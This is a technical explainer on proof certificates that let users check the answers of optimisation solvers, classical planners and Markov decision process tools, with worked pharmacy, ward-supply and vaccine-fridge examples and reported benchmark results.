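Suppose some of the ingredients are spoiled, so the pharmacy can make only two batches of the first medicine. The linear program's best plan is now 2 batches of the first and 1⅓ of the second, which treats 8⅔ patients. If the pharmacy can make only whole batches, the best plan is two and one, which treats 8. Multipliers alone cannot prove that no whole-batch plan does better, because the fractional plan satisfies every constraint and treats more than 8 patients. But they do prove that 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8⅔, and if *x* and *y*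 are whole numbers, so is 3*x* + 2*y*, so we can round the bound down to 8.

Often a proof also has to split into cases. If *x* is a whole number, then either *x* ≤ 0 or *x* ≥ 1, and anything that follows in both cases is true. Cheung and colleagues give an example with three constraints:

(a) 2*x* + 3*y* ≥ 1
(b) 3*x* − 4*y* ≤ 2
(c) −*x* + 6*y* ≤ 3

Fractions such as *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.2 can satisfy all three, but whole numbers cannot. Their proof, slightly rearranged, has eleven lines. Subtracting an "at most" inequality means reversing it and adding.

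| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* ≤ 0 | Assumption | 1 |
| 2 | *y* ≤ 0 | Assumption | 2 |
| 3 | 0 ≥ 1 | (a) − 2 × line 1 − 3 × line 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | *y* ≥ 1 | Assumption | 4 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | 2 × line 4 − ⅓ × (c) − ⅓ × line 1 | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 0 ≥ 1 | Lines 3 and 5, as *y* ≤ 0 or *y* ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 7 | *x* ≥ 1 | Assumption | 7 |
| 8 | *y* ≥ ¼ | ¾ × line 7 − ¼ × (b) | 7 |
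| 9 | *y* ≥ 1 | Line 8, rounded up | 7 |
| 10 | 0 ≥ 1 | 14/3 × line 9 − ⅓ × (b) − (c) | 7 |
| 11 | 0 ≥ 1 | Lines 6 and 10, as *x* ≤ 0 or *x* ≥ 1 | None |

The last line is a contradiction that rests on no assumption, so the constraints have no whole-number solution. The same method can prove that no plan scores higher than a given one, by adding the constraint that the score must be higher and deriving a contradiction.

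A linear program's certificate needs only one number per constraint, but for whole-number problems the proof must cover every case, and each split can double the number of cases. Thirty yes-or-no decisions could in principle produce over a billion, though a good solver (the program that searches for the best solution) rules out most of them in large groups. Cheung and colleagues point out that short certificates may not exist for some whole-number problems. The checker then still has to read the whole proof, and its work is easier than the solver's only because it doesn't have to search for what to try next.

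### VIPR: logging the proof during the search

In *proof logging*, the solver records its reasoning as it searches. The table above follows a format called VIPR, which Cheung and colleagues introduced for integer programs, including those that mix whole-number and continuous quantities. A VIPR file contains the problem, the solution, the claimed limits on the best score, and a list of derived inequalities with reasons. The checker reads the list from top to bottom and uses only what it has already accepted. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a new version of the solver SCIP, lists three kinds of reason: adding up inequalities with multipliers, rounding, and combining cases.

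Solvers use many more techniques than this, and each has to be translated into these simple steps. The checker then only has to verify the steps, regardless of which technique produced them. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) shows how to translate one of these techniques.

Most solvers also work with rounded decimals and accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a supplier charges a £50 fee for any order. A common model uses a variable *z* that is 1 if the pharmacy orders and 0 otherwise, and requires the number of vials to be at most 1,000,000 × *z*. A solver that tolerates errors of up to a millionth can set *z* to 0.000001, treat that as 0, and order one vial for almost no fee. An exact checker would reject this plan. *RPX* (2026), which certifies that rewritten versions of integer programs match the originals, likewise warns that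 exact arithmetic and ordinary solvers can disagree when a plan is close to the tolerance. A builder should therefore expect the checker to reject some plans that the solver accepted, and should choose the model's constants carefully.

SCIP now has an exact mode that allows no tolerance and can write VIPR files. In tests on a standard collection of problems with a two-hour limit, the default version finished 342 runs and the exact mode finished 161. The exact mode was around ten times slower overall, but only three to four times slower than a version of SCIP restricted to the same techniques. Much of the gap may therefore close as developers adapt more techniques to the exact mode. Writing and checking the certificate takes no longer than solving the problem.

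The certificate also doesn't cover the simplifications SCIP makes before the search begins, such as removing redundant constraints, because VIPR cannot yet express them. The proof of optimality therefore applies only to the simplified problem. A separate certificate confirms that the final plan satisfies the original constraints, but neither certificate would show if the simplification had wrongly removed a better plan. For problems with only yes-or-no decisions and whole-number data, another method can certify the simplification. In other cases, a user who wants the full guarantee has to trust the simplification or switch it off.

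### VeriPB: proofs about yes-or-no decisions

*Pseudo-Boolean* problems are integer programs in which every variable is 0 or 1. VeriPB is a proof format and checker for them. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre and colleagues) explains its proof lines with small examples, one of which fits a pharmacy that needs 400 vials. Suppliers 1, 2 and 3 have 200, 500 and 100, and each sells its whole stock or nothing. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ record which suppliers the pharmacy uses, the constraint is 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 4. If this is constraint number 6, a proof might contain the line `pol 6 s ~x2 2 * + x3 w 2 d`, which the checker carries out from left to right:

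| Part of the line | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `6` | Fetch constraint 6 | 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 4 |
| `s` | Reduce any coefficient above 4 to 4 | 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 4 |
| `~x2 2 * +` | Add 1 − *x*₂ ≥ 0 twice | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 2 |
| `x3 w` | Remove *x*₃, allowing for its largest contribution | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ 1 |
| `2 d` | Divide by 2 and round up | *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 |

So the pharmacy must use supplier 1 or supplier 2. The line omits this conclusion because the checker derives it.

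Another type of line gives only the conclusion, here that the pharmacy must use supplier 2. The checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. In this case the contradiction is immediate, because the other two suppliers have only 300 vials between them. Such lines are easy for a solver to write, but the checker may have to search thousands of constraints for the consequences unless the line also lists which constraints to use. A third type can introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a condition, or add a constraint that does not follow from the others but provably leaves the best score unchanged.

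To certify that a plan is the cheapest, the solver must log the plan and a proof that no plan costs less. If the solver stops early, the checker can still confirm the limits on cost proved so far, which is useful for a planner with a deadline. If the cheapest plan found by four o'clock costs £1,100 and the log proves that every plan costs at least £1,050, the tool can certify that the plan is within £50 of the cheapest possible.

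VIPR, unlike VeriPB, allows continuous quantities, but VeriPB suits a wider range of solvers. In a thesis on the VeriPB approach, Oertel emphasises that one checker can serve many kinds of solver, and that a solver can produce a pseudo-Boolean proof without itself reasoning in pseudo-Boolean terms.

### What logging costs and which errors it finds

Koops and colleagues added logging to two pseudo-Boolean solvers, Sat4j and RoundingSat, and ran them on 875 problems from a 2024 competition. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) did the same for a solver that breaks an optimisation problem into a series of smaller ones. The table shows the median results.

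| Solver | Extra solving time due to logging | Checking time ÷ solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Sat4j, arithmetic reasoning | 2.6% | 0.54 |
| Sat4j, purely logical reasoning | 9.7% | 1.33 |
| RoundingSat | 2.7% | 1.43 |
| Hitting-set solver | 10.7% | 5.88 |

Logging usually adds little time, and checking typically takes between half and six times as long as solving. The worst cases matter more to someone who has to deliver a certified plan on time. For RoundingSat, the slowest check took 19 times as long as solving, and the checkers ran out of memory or disk space on 10 of the 555 problems it solved. For Sat4j's logical version, the slowest check took 338 times as long as solving, mainly because its proof lines do not list the constraints the checker should use. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), on a solver that satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible,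 reports a median logging overhead of 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long with logging. A builder should measure these times on the tool's own problems and set a time limit after which the tool offers the plan without a certificate and labels it as uncertified.

Logging also reveals errors. In the hitting-set experiments, the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported nine times, on four different problems, that it had found the best solution. An exact version of SCIP gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors but not bugs, and only checking each answer protects the user from both. The errors were few among hundreds of problems, and ordinary use would probably not have revealed them, because a plan slightly worse than the best looks normal.

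Some of the bugs that Koops and colleagues found did not cause wrong answers. RoundingSat was deriving some constraints that were true but weaker than its designers intended, which can only slow the search. Extensive testing had missed such bugs. They were discovered because the inequality in the proof did not match the one in the solver's memory. A rejected certificate therefore does not prove the plan wrong, since the error may be in the plan, in the solver's reasoning or only in the code that writes the log.

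### Checkers with proofs of their own

VIPR's original checker, viprchk, is an ordinary program without a correctness proof. Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, constructed simple certificates on which it gives wrong or ambiguous answers. To save memory, each line of a certificate can state which later line will be the last to use it, so that the checker can then delete it. One weakness is that viprchk relies on this information, which comes from the solver it is supposed to check. Wood and colleagues consider it unlikely that an established solver would produce such certificates, but the format allows them. Partly because the format had only been described informally, they wrote a precise definition of a valid certificate, translated it into a logical formula, and used a proof tool to verify that the formula is true exactly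 when the certificate is valid.

A *formally verified checker* comes with a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a certificate, the conclusion is true of the problem in the input file. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists several, including cake_vipr for VIPR and cake_pb, or CakePB, for pseudo-Boolean proofs. Organisers of the annual competitions for logic solvers use some of these checkers to audit the entrants' answers. VeriPB, which is not formally verified, first fills in the missing details of a VeriPB proof so that no searching remains, and CakePB then checks the expanded proof. An error in VeriPB can make CakePB reject a good proof but not accept a false conclusion. The proof about CakePB covers the machine code that the computer runs, so users do not have to trust a compiler either.

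Another option is to check the certificate inside a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. *PBLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check VeriPB proofs, producing a theorem that other Lean proofs can use. On one problem, however, the check took about 200 seconds, compared with less than one second for CakePB. The faster checker is the obvious choice for a pharmacy that needs a new plan every afternoon, but a theorem may be worth the wait when the result is one step in a longer argument that people will rely on for years.

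A verified checker still depends on a correct input file, which a program must produce from records such as the pharmacy's clearance table. *PBLean* notes that researchers have also verified the translation into inequalities for certain problems about networks. A tool builder could verify the translation for a fixed type of problem, such as assigning drivers to deliveries.

### When the plan is a sequence of actions

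In action-based planning models, the plan is its own certificate that it works. Suppose a ward urgently needs a box of a drug that the hospital has run out of. The model has three actions:

| Action | Requires | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a box from another hospital | Nothing | A box is in the pharmacy | £20 |
| Carry the box to the ward | A box in the pharmacy | The box is on the ward and no longer in the pharmacy | £10 |
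| Have a courier bring a box to the ward | Nothing | A box is on the ward | £40 |

The tool recommends borrowing a box and carrying it to the ward. A plan validator, such as VAL or INVAL, simulates the plan step by step. Borrowing requires nothing, so it is possible at the start. The box is then in the pharmacy, so it can be carried to the ward. At the end there is a box on the ward, as required, and the total cost is £30. This proves that the plan works in the model at that cost, but doesn't show whether a cheaper plan exists.

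When a tool reports that no plan exists, there is no plan to simulate. The tool can instead prove that the goal is out of reach by describing a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no state in which the goal is met, and has no action leading out of it. If the other hospital has no stock and the courier is not running, the only remaining action is carrying a box from the pharmacy. The starting state alone is then enough, because there is no box to carry. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) illustrates the problem with the puzzle Rush Hour, in which a red car must get out of a traffic jam. In some starting positions, another car will block it whatever the player does.

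The sets in realistic problems are too large to list, so certificates describe them with logical formulas. These formulas must let the checker quickly test whether one set contains another. Nicodemus wrote a checker for such certificates, proved it correct in Lean, and reported a bug in an earlier checker called Helve.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend this idea to costs. Their certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the amount spent on reaching it. The description is an *invariant*, a condition that stays true whatever actions anyone takes. For the ward's drug, a suitable invariant has two parts:

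- If there is a box in the pharmacy, the hospital has spent at least £20.
- If there is a box on the ward, the hospital has spent at least £30.

The certificate must include proofs of three statements, or lemmas. The *initial state lemma* is that the invariant holds at the start, when the hospital has spent nothing. This is true because there is no box in either place, so neither part of the invariant applies.

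The *inductivity lemma* states that if the invariant holds before an action, it also holds afterwards. There are three actions to check. Borrowing puts a box in the pharmacy and costs £20, so the hospital has then spent at least £20. If there was also a box on the ward, the hospital had already spent at least £30. Carrying requires a box in the pharmacy, so the hospital had already spent at least £20, and the extra £10 brings the total to at least £30. The courier costs £40, which satisfies both parts of the invariant.

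The *goal lemma* states that whenever the invariant holds and the goal is met, the cost is at least the claimed minimum. The goal is to have a box on the ward, and under the second part of the invariant, the cost is at least the claimed minimum whenever a box is there, so the lemma follows directly.

Together, the three lemmas show that no plan can cost less than £30. Every plan starts from a pair that satisfies the invariant, and each action leads to another such pair. A successful plan ends with a box on the ward, and the invariant then implies that the hospital has spent at least £30. The argument covers plans of any length, although the checker only has to examine a single step for each action.

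The invariant needs its first part, even though the second part is the claim that matters. With the second part alone, the initial state and goal lemmas would still hold, but the inductivity lemma would fail. Nothing would exclude a box that reached the pharmacy for free, and carrying that box to the ward would bring the total to only £10. The checker would reject the certificate even though the claim is true. An invariant therefore has to include enough about the intermediate states to make each step provable, but it does not have to be exact. This one allows a state that cannot occur in the model, in which the hospital has spent £10 but has no box anywhere, and the proof still holds.

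To write all this in VeriPB's format, Dold and colleagues use a yes-or-no variable for each fact and store the cost as a binary number. A second copy of these variables describes the situation after an action. The verification program confirms that the encoding matches the original task, so it rejects the certificate if the planner misread the task and encoded a different one. It also gets the plan's cost from the validator and has VeriPB check the three proofs.

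The tool also has to find the invariant, and A* search already produces most of what it needs. A* records the states it has explored and the lowest cost at which it reached each one, and these pairs go straight into the invariant. A* leaves a state it has reached unexplored if an estimate of the remaining cost indicates that continuing could not lead to a cheaper plan. The part of the program that made the estimate must justify it with a small certificate built from the same kinds of lemma. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for two common estimation methods. One solves a simplified version of the task in advance, ignoring some of the facts. The other, *h*ᵐᵃˣ, ignores that actions can undo facts and counts the cost of achieving several facts as the cost of the most expensive one.

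With a certificate, users no longer have to trust the programmer to ensure that these estimates are never too high. If a bug makes an estimate too high and A* misses a better plan, no valid proof of the three lemmas exists, so a sound checker will reject whatever the tool supplies. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a formalisation that AI models wrote for the proof assistant Isabelle, separately checks the reasoning behind the certificates.

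Dold and colleagues judge their certificates by five criteria from earlier work by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson:

- *Soundness*: if the checker accepts a certificate, the plan really is the cheapest in the model.
- *Completeness*: every cheapest plan has a certificate.
- *Efficient generation*: producing certificates slows the planner down by a reasonable amount, at most polynomially.
- *Efficient verification*: the checking time grows at most polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.
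- *Generality*: many different planning methods can produce the certificates efficiently.

The earlier work had proposed two kinds of certificate. One could make the task exponentially larger, and the other was sound and complete but seemed closely tied to particular ways of searching and estimating. Dold and colleagues argue that their certificates meet all five criteria, though they describe generality as a conjecture, supported by the two methods of estimation. Verification is efficient in the sense that checking time is reasonable relative to the size of the certificate, but the certificate lists every state that A* explored, and on a hard task there may be millions.

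The paper proves that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that producing the proofs for the estimates also adds at most a constant factor. It does not measure the slowdown, so the factor could be 1.1 or 50. Pseudo-Boolean solvers use the same proof format with low overhead, which is encouraging, but a planner's log has a different structure. Anyone who wants to certify action plans under time pressure will therefore have to build a prototype and time it.

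## Certifying a recommendation when outcomes are uncertain

If each action has only one outcome, a plan is its own proof that it works, but an express order can fail. Simulating the pharmacy's policy a million times and counting the failures would give an estimate rather than a proof. A certificate for a Markov decision process assigns each state a number, much as the invariants for action plans linked each state to a minimum cost. The checker again has to examine only single steps.

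### One number for each state

In the pharmacy example, the tool recommends an express order whenever stock is low. Suppose the claim is that, under this policy, the drug runs out with probability at most 4% if stock starts full, and at most 9% if it starts low. The certificate assigns 0.04 to "full", 0.09 to "low", 1 to "out", because the drug has already run out there, and 0 to "resupplied". For each state where the process continues, the checker computes the average number after one step and confirms that it is no larger than the state's own number.

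| State | Claimed limit | Average after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.04 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 | Pass |
| Low | 0.09 | 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.088 | Pass |

This condition is called a *Bellman inequality*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It limits the risk because no step can raise the average. If a large number of shortages all start with full stock, each starts with the number 0.04, so their average stays at or below 0.04. Every shortage in which the drug has run out has the number 1, and the others have numbers of at least 0. The drug can therefore have run out in at most 4% of the shortages, however long the process lasts.

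A tool that claimed limits of 0.03 for "full" and 0.08 for "low" would fail the check. The limit for "low" would pass, since 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.0785, but the average from "full" would be 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032, which is more than 0.03. The rejection is correct, because the exact risks are about 0.032 and 0.081. But a checker can also reject true claims. Limits of 0.04 and 0.11 are both true, yet 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044, which is more than 0.04. Because each limit is checked against the other, a tool cannot simply add a safety margin to one of them.

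The table covers only the recommended action. If the inequality holds for both actions in "low", the limit applies whatever the pharmacist does, even if they choose differently each time. The values 0.12 for "full" and 0.29 for "low" satisfy the inequality for both actions. A tool could show a pharmacist with low stock a certified risk of at most 9% if they follow the advice throughout and at most 29% if they don't.

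*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) turns this idea into a general method for finite-state MDPs. The exact risks are a *fixed point*, which means that averaging them over the next step gives the same numbers back. There can be other fixed points. For example, if we treat a finished process as staying where it is, assigning 1 to all four pharmacy states also gives a fixed point. The true risks are the smallest fixed point, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem implies that any numbers that satisfy the inequality are at least as large as the true risks.

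### Proving that no policy does much better

To show that its advice is close to the best possible, the tool must also prove that no policy has a much lower risk. An obvious approach is to reverse the inequality and look for numbers that no action can lower on average. For the pharmacy, 0.03 for "full" and 0.075 for "low" have this property. The average from "full" is 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03, and the average from "low" is 0.0785 with an express order and 0.2225 with waiting.

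No policy gets the risk from "full" below 3%, but the reversed inequality does not prove this. Suppose the model had a third action in "low", sending every patient who needs the drug to another hospital, which leaves stock low with certainty. A pharmacist who did this forever would never run out, so the lowest possible risk would be zero. Yet 0.03 and 0.075 would still satisfy the reversed inequality, because the new action leads from "low" back to "low", where the number is the same 0.075.

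The certificate therefore adds a count of steps to "out":

| State | Claimed minimum risk | Steps to "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.03 | 2 |
| Low | 0.075 | 1 |
| Out | 1 | 0 |
| Resupplied | 0 | No finite number |

The checker confirms that every state with a claim above zero has a finite count, and that from each such state except "out", every action has some chance of leading to a state with a lower count. In the original model, both actions in "low" can lead directly to "out", and "full" can lead to "low". The check fails in the model with the third action because sending patients away in "low" leads only back to "low", so the count does not fall.

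With the step counts, the argument for upper limits works in reverse. From "full" or "low", there is always some chance of running out within two steps, whatever the pharmacist does, so every shortage eventually ends with either the drug running out or deliveries resuming. The average number has not fallen below 0.03, and at that point only the shortages in which the drug ran out contribute to it, so they must make up at least 3% of all shortages. An upper limit doesn't need step counts, because a shortage that continued forever without the drug running out would only make the true risk lower than the claimed limit.

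Together, the two certificates prove that, from "full", the recommended policy has a risk of at most 4% and no policy has a risk below 3%, so the recommendation is within one percentage point of the best. More digits narrow the gap, since 0.0323 and 0.0807 pass as upper limits and 0.0322 and 0.0805 pass as lower limits.

Guarantees that something good will happen also need step counts. With the third action available, a tool might assign probability 1 to regular deliveries resuming from "low", since sending patients away never reduces that probability. Chatterjee and colleagues count steps towards the goal using only actions that maintain the assigned probability. The guarantee fails this check because the only such action leads back to "low".

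The same method can certify average costs. Under the recommended policy, the average number of express orders is at most 1.62 from "low" and 0.65 from "full". From "low", there is one order now and an average of at most 0.95 × 0.65 later, for a total of at most 1.6175. From "full", the average is at most 0.4 × 1.62 = 0.648. Here even an upper limit needs step counts to the end of the process, because the usual convention assigns an infinite cost to a process that never ends.

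### Why rounding invalidates certificates

Tools commonly find these numbers by repetition. They can start with 1 for both "full" and "low", then repeatedly replace each number with its average after one step. For the recommended policy, "full" goes from 1 to 0.4, stays at 0.4 for a round, then drops to 0.172. Both numbers fall toward the exact risks without going below them. If the arithmetic is exact, every pair is a valid certificate. Starting from 0 gives lower limits in the same way. *Interval iteration* runs both sequences and stops when the gap between them is small enough.

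Most programs, however, use *floating-point* arithmetic, which typically keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. An inequality with no slack can then fail because of an error in the last digit. For example, if the computer rounds each result to three decimal places, the repetition ends at 0.032 and 0.080. The exact average from "low" is 0.95 × 0.032 + 0.05 = 0.0804, which exceeds 0.080, so an exact checker rejects the certificate. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason.

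They propose two remedies. One is *safe rounding*, which always rounds up when approaching from above and down when approaching from below. With three decimal places, the repetition from above then ends at 0.034 and 0.083, which pass. But it gets stuck there, slightly above the exact risks. On some models this slows the method or prevents it from closing the gap as far as the user wants.

The other remedy, *smoothing*, moves each number only part of the way to its new average. When "full" stays at 0.4 for a round, its inequality holds with equality and leaves no room for rounding errors. With smoothing, the numbers eventually change in every round, which creates some slack. Any numbers that pass the smoothed test also pass the original one, so the checker can stay the same. However, the repetition takes more rounds. The best floating-point version in the tests combined safe rounding with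 light smoothing that moved each number 95% of the way.

A tool can also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions. The researchers did this with *policy iteration*, which solves the equations for one policy, improves the policy and repeats. This method never produced an invalid certificate, but the fractions can become very long. Each approach certified some problems that the other could not, so a builder could run both at once and use whichever finishes first.

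### Speed, size and what remains unverified

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, an established program for analysing MDPs, and tested it on 447 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Exact policy iteration or the best floating-point version certified 396 (89%). With exact arithmetic, producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as solving the problem without one. With floating-point arithmetic, it took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Checking the certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their code.

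They also built a separate checker and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. It takes a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million. Much of that time is spent reading files, so a better file format would probably let it handle larger models. Producing the certificates is also a bottleneck, and usually times out for models with more than ten million states.

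Models can quickly outgrow a million states. If a pharmacy's model distinguishes 20 stock levels for a drug, ten lengths of the shortage so far and four supplier conditions, it has 800 states. A model that covers two such drugs has 640,000 states, and one that covers three has 512 million. A hospital could certify the plan for each drug separately, but then the proof could not cover decisions that link the drugs, such as how to divide a shared budget for express orders.

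The proof about the checker starts from a finished table of states and probabilities. Storm builds this table from a short description in a modelling language. Nobody has verified that step or the code that writes the table and certificate to files and reads them back. If Storm misread a failure rate of 0.05 as 0.005, the checker could accept a certificate computed from the wrong rate. With four states, a person can check the table against the description. For a large model, a second, independently written program could rebuild the table and compare it with Storm's.

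### Several requirements at once

Hospitals rarely care about only one number. Suppose the pharmacy has low stock and wants a risk of running out of at most 20%, with at most 0.7 express orders per shortage on average. Always ordering meets the risk limit but averages 1.6 orders, while always waiting meets the order limit but carries a risk of 28.6%. No deterministic policy meets both limits, because starting with an express order makes the average at least one, and starting by waiting makes the risk at least 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.081, or about 22.4%.

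A policy that sometimes orders and sometimes waits, at random, can satisfy both. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, certify answers to questions with several requirements, such as whether a system can reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 while the probability of an error stays below 0.2. Their certificate lists how often, on average, the policy takes each action before the process ends. They do not consider limits on the number of orders, but the same kind of inequality can express them. For the pharmacy, a suitable list is 0.67 for carrying on in "full", 0.82 for waiting and 0.70 for express orders. The checker makes four comparisons:

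| What the checker compares | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Visits to "full" cover all arrivals there | 0.67 ≥ 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 |
| Visits to "low" cover the start and all arrivals there | 0.82 + 0.70 = 1.52 ≥ 1 + 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 1.514 |
| The risk of running out is within its limit | 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.199 ≤ 0.2 |
| The number of express orders is within its limit | 0.70 ≤ 0.7 |

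The policy follows from the list. Whenever stock is low, the pharmacist places an express order with probability 0.70/1.52, or about 46%, and otherwise waits. Baier and colleagues point out that someone who received only the policy would have to calculate its probabilities to verify the claim, whereas checking the certificate requires only simple comparisons. Staff may reasonably object to deciding at random whether to order a patient's medicine, in which case the hospital has to relax one of its limits. For example, placing one express order and then waiting has a risk of 15.9% and uses one order per shortage.

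If no policy satisfies all the requirements, the tool can prove that too. Suppose the hospital asks for a risk of at most 15% with the same limit of 0.7 orders. The certificate assigns a weight to each requirement, here 0.12 for each express order and 1 for running out. It then uses the reversed inequality to give lower limits on the weighted total, 0.27 for "low" and 0.108 for "full". Waiting gives 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.281, and ordering gives 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.108 = 0.2726. Both are at least 0.27, so every policy that starts from "low" has a weighted total of at least 0.27. But a policy that kept to both limits would have a total of at most 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.234, so no such policy exists.

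This is the same kind of contradiction as the one that proved the pharmacy could not treat 12 patients. The tool finds the prices by linear programming. They can also help with negotiation. In this model, each extra express order reduces the risk by 12.7 percentage points, whichever policy the pharmacist follows, so a manager can see what a larger budget would achieve.

Since the tool doesn't know in advance whether the answer is yes or no, it may have to solve two linear programs instead of one. Solving them was fast in the tests. For a model of computers competing for a shared resource, with 10,610 states and five requirements, finding the certificate took 0.07 seconds, compared with almost 14 seconds to build the model and set up the linear program. The certificates can also identify a small part of the model that is enough to prove the claim. For one network protocol with 14,727 states,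 one such part had only 0.6% of the states. A part this small could help someone understand a result, but searches for the smallest one often exceeded the five-minute limit, and for some claims the program found nothing smaller than the whole model.

Some requirements concern a process that never ends, such as "whenever stock falls low, it eventually recovers". Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend the method to these requirements in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. The certificate must also identify the groups of states in which the process can stay forever, and prove which requirements the process can satisfy together while there. The certificate grows in proportion to the model's size but exponentially with the number of requirements, because it may contain a separate proof for each combination of requirements. There are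 eight combinations for three requirements and 1,024 for ten.

Certification at most doubled the running time for many of the 165 problems tested, though a few took much longer. Fixed-point certificates were faster to produce for a single requirement. A builder should therefore use them when one requirement is enough, and keep the list of simultaneous requirements short.

### Continuous systems and learned controllers

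The temperature of a vaccine fridge can take any value within a range, so a certificate can't list a number for every state and instead needs a formula that assigns a number to each temperature. If the average number after one step is never higher than the current one, the sequence of numbers is a *supermartingale*, a term from the theory of gambling for a game in which a player's money never grows on average. The numbers 0.04 and 0.09 for the pharmacy also form a supermartingale.

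Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a version for systems that have to reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function *V* with four properties:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 in every possible starting state.
- *V* is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is some number greater than 1.
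- Outside the target, wherever *V* is at most λ, its average after one step is lower by at least a fixed amount.

The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The average of *V* starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so *V* can reach λ in at most a fraction 1/λ of cases. The system cannot stay outside the target forever, because the fixed decrease would eventually make *V* negative. Dividing the pharmacy's numbers by 0.09 gives "low" the value 1 and "out" about 11.1, so the formula gives a 91% chance of reaching "resupplied", as before.

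A fridge that should be at 5°C but has warmed to 7°C gives a continuous example. Each hour the fridge removes half of the excess, but there is a one in ten chance that somebody leaves the door open, which adds 3°C. The goal is to get down to 6.4°C before the temperature reaches 10°C. Let *d* be the number of degrees above 5°C. The formula *V* = *d*/2 is 1 at the start and 2.5 at 10°C, so it certifies a probability of only 60%. With *V* = *d*²/4, the value at 10°C is 6.25 and the guarantee improves to 84%. To check this, we calculate the average of *d*² after an hour, which is 0.25*d*² + 0.3*d* + 0.9. This is at least 0.15 less than *d*² whenever *d* is 1.4 or more. The true probability is about 98.9%.

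Both guarantees are correct, but neither limit is close to the true risk. Researchers use neural networks to get closer because they are more flexible. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that neural networks can give tighter limits than linear formulas, and that adding neurons can tighten the limits further. But neural networks are difficult to check, because the inequality must hold at infinitely many points, and testing a million of them proves nothing about the points in between. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses interval-bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a small box. If the worst value in the range satisfies the inequality, so does every point in the box. The checker has to cover the whole region with such boxes, and their number can grow exponentially with the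 number of quantities in the state.

These methods can also certify a *learned controller*, a neural network that has learned through trial and error which actions to take. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tested this on a simulated agent crossing a square, nine-room building from one corner to the opposite one. The agent has to avoid touching certain walls while random noise disturbs every step. When a single network was trained for the whole trip, the agent occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not certify any probability of success.

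The researchers then split the trip into shorter ones between rooms, each with its own network, its own certificate and a time limit of four hours. This worked for enough of the short trips to form a three-stage route. The certified probabilities were modest, such as 75.1% for one trip to the next room and 57.7% for a trip two rooms along. Combining trips lowers the guarantee further, so going up one room (72.3%) and then across one (72.2%) has a guarantee of only 52%. However, the agent never touched a wall in the runs the researchers plotted, so the controllers may be much safer than their certificates can prove.

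Part of the gap comes from the formula 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues improve it by noting that a system with a limited step size needs a minimum number of steps to reach danger, and that the average of *V* shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With typical numbers from the nine rooms, this raises the guarantee from 90% to 91.8% for λ = 10, and from 99% to 99.87% for λ = 100. The improvement matters most for guarantees close to 100%, where the old formula would require a ten times larger λ.

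All this assumes known system equations, a known noise distribution, and a state that stays within a bounded region. Certification took hours of computing even though the agent's state had only two coordinates. For most planning problems, builders will probably do better dividing stock or temperature into levels and using a finite model, as long as the probabilities account for the lost detail. Continuous certificates make more sense for equipment with well-understood physics and few changing quantities, such as a refrigeration unit.

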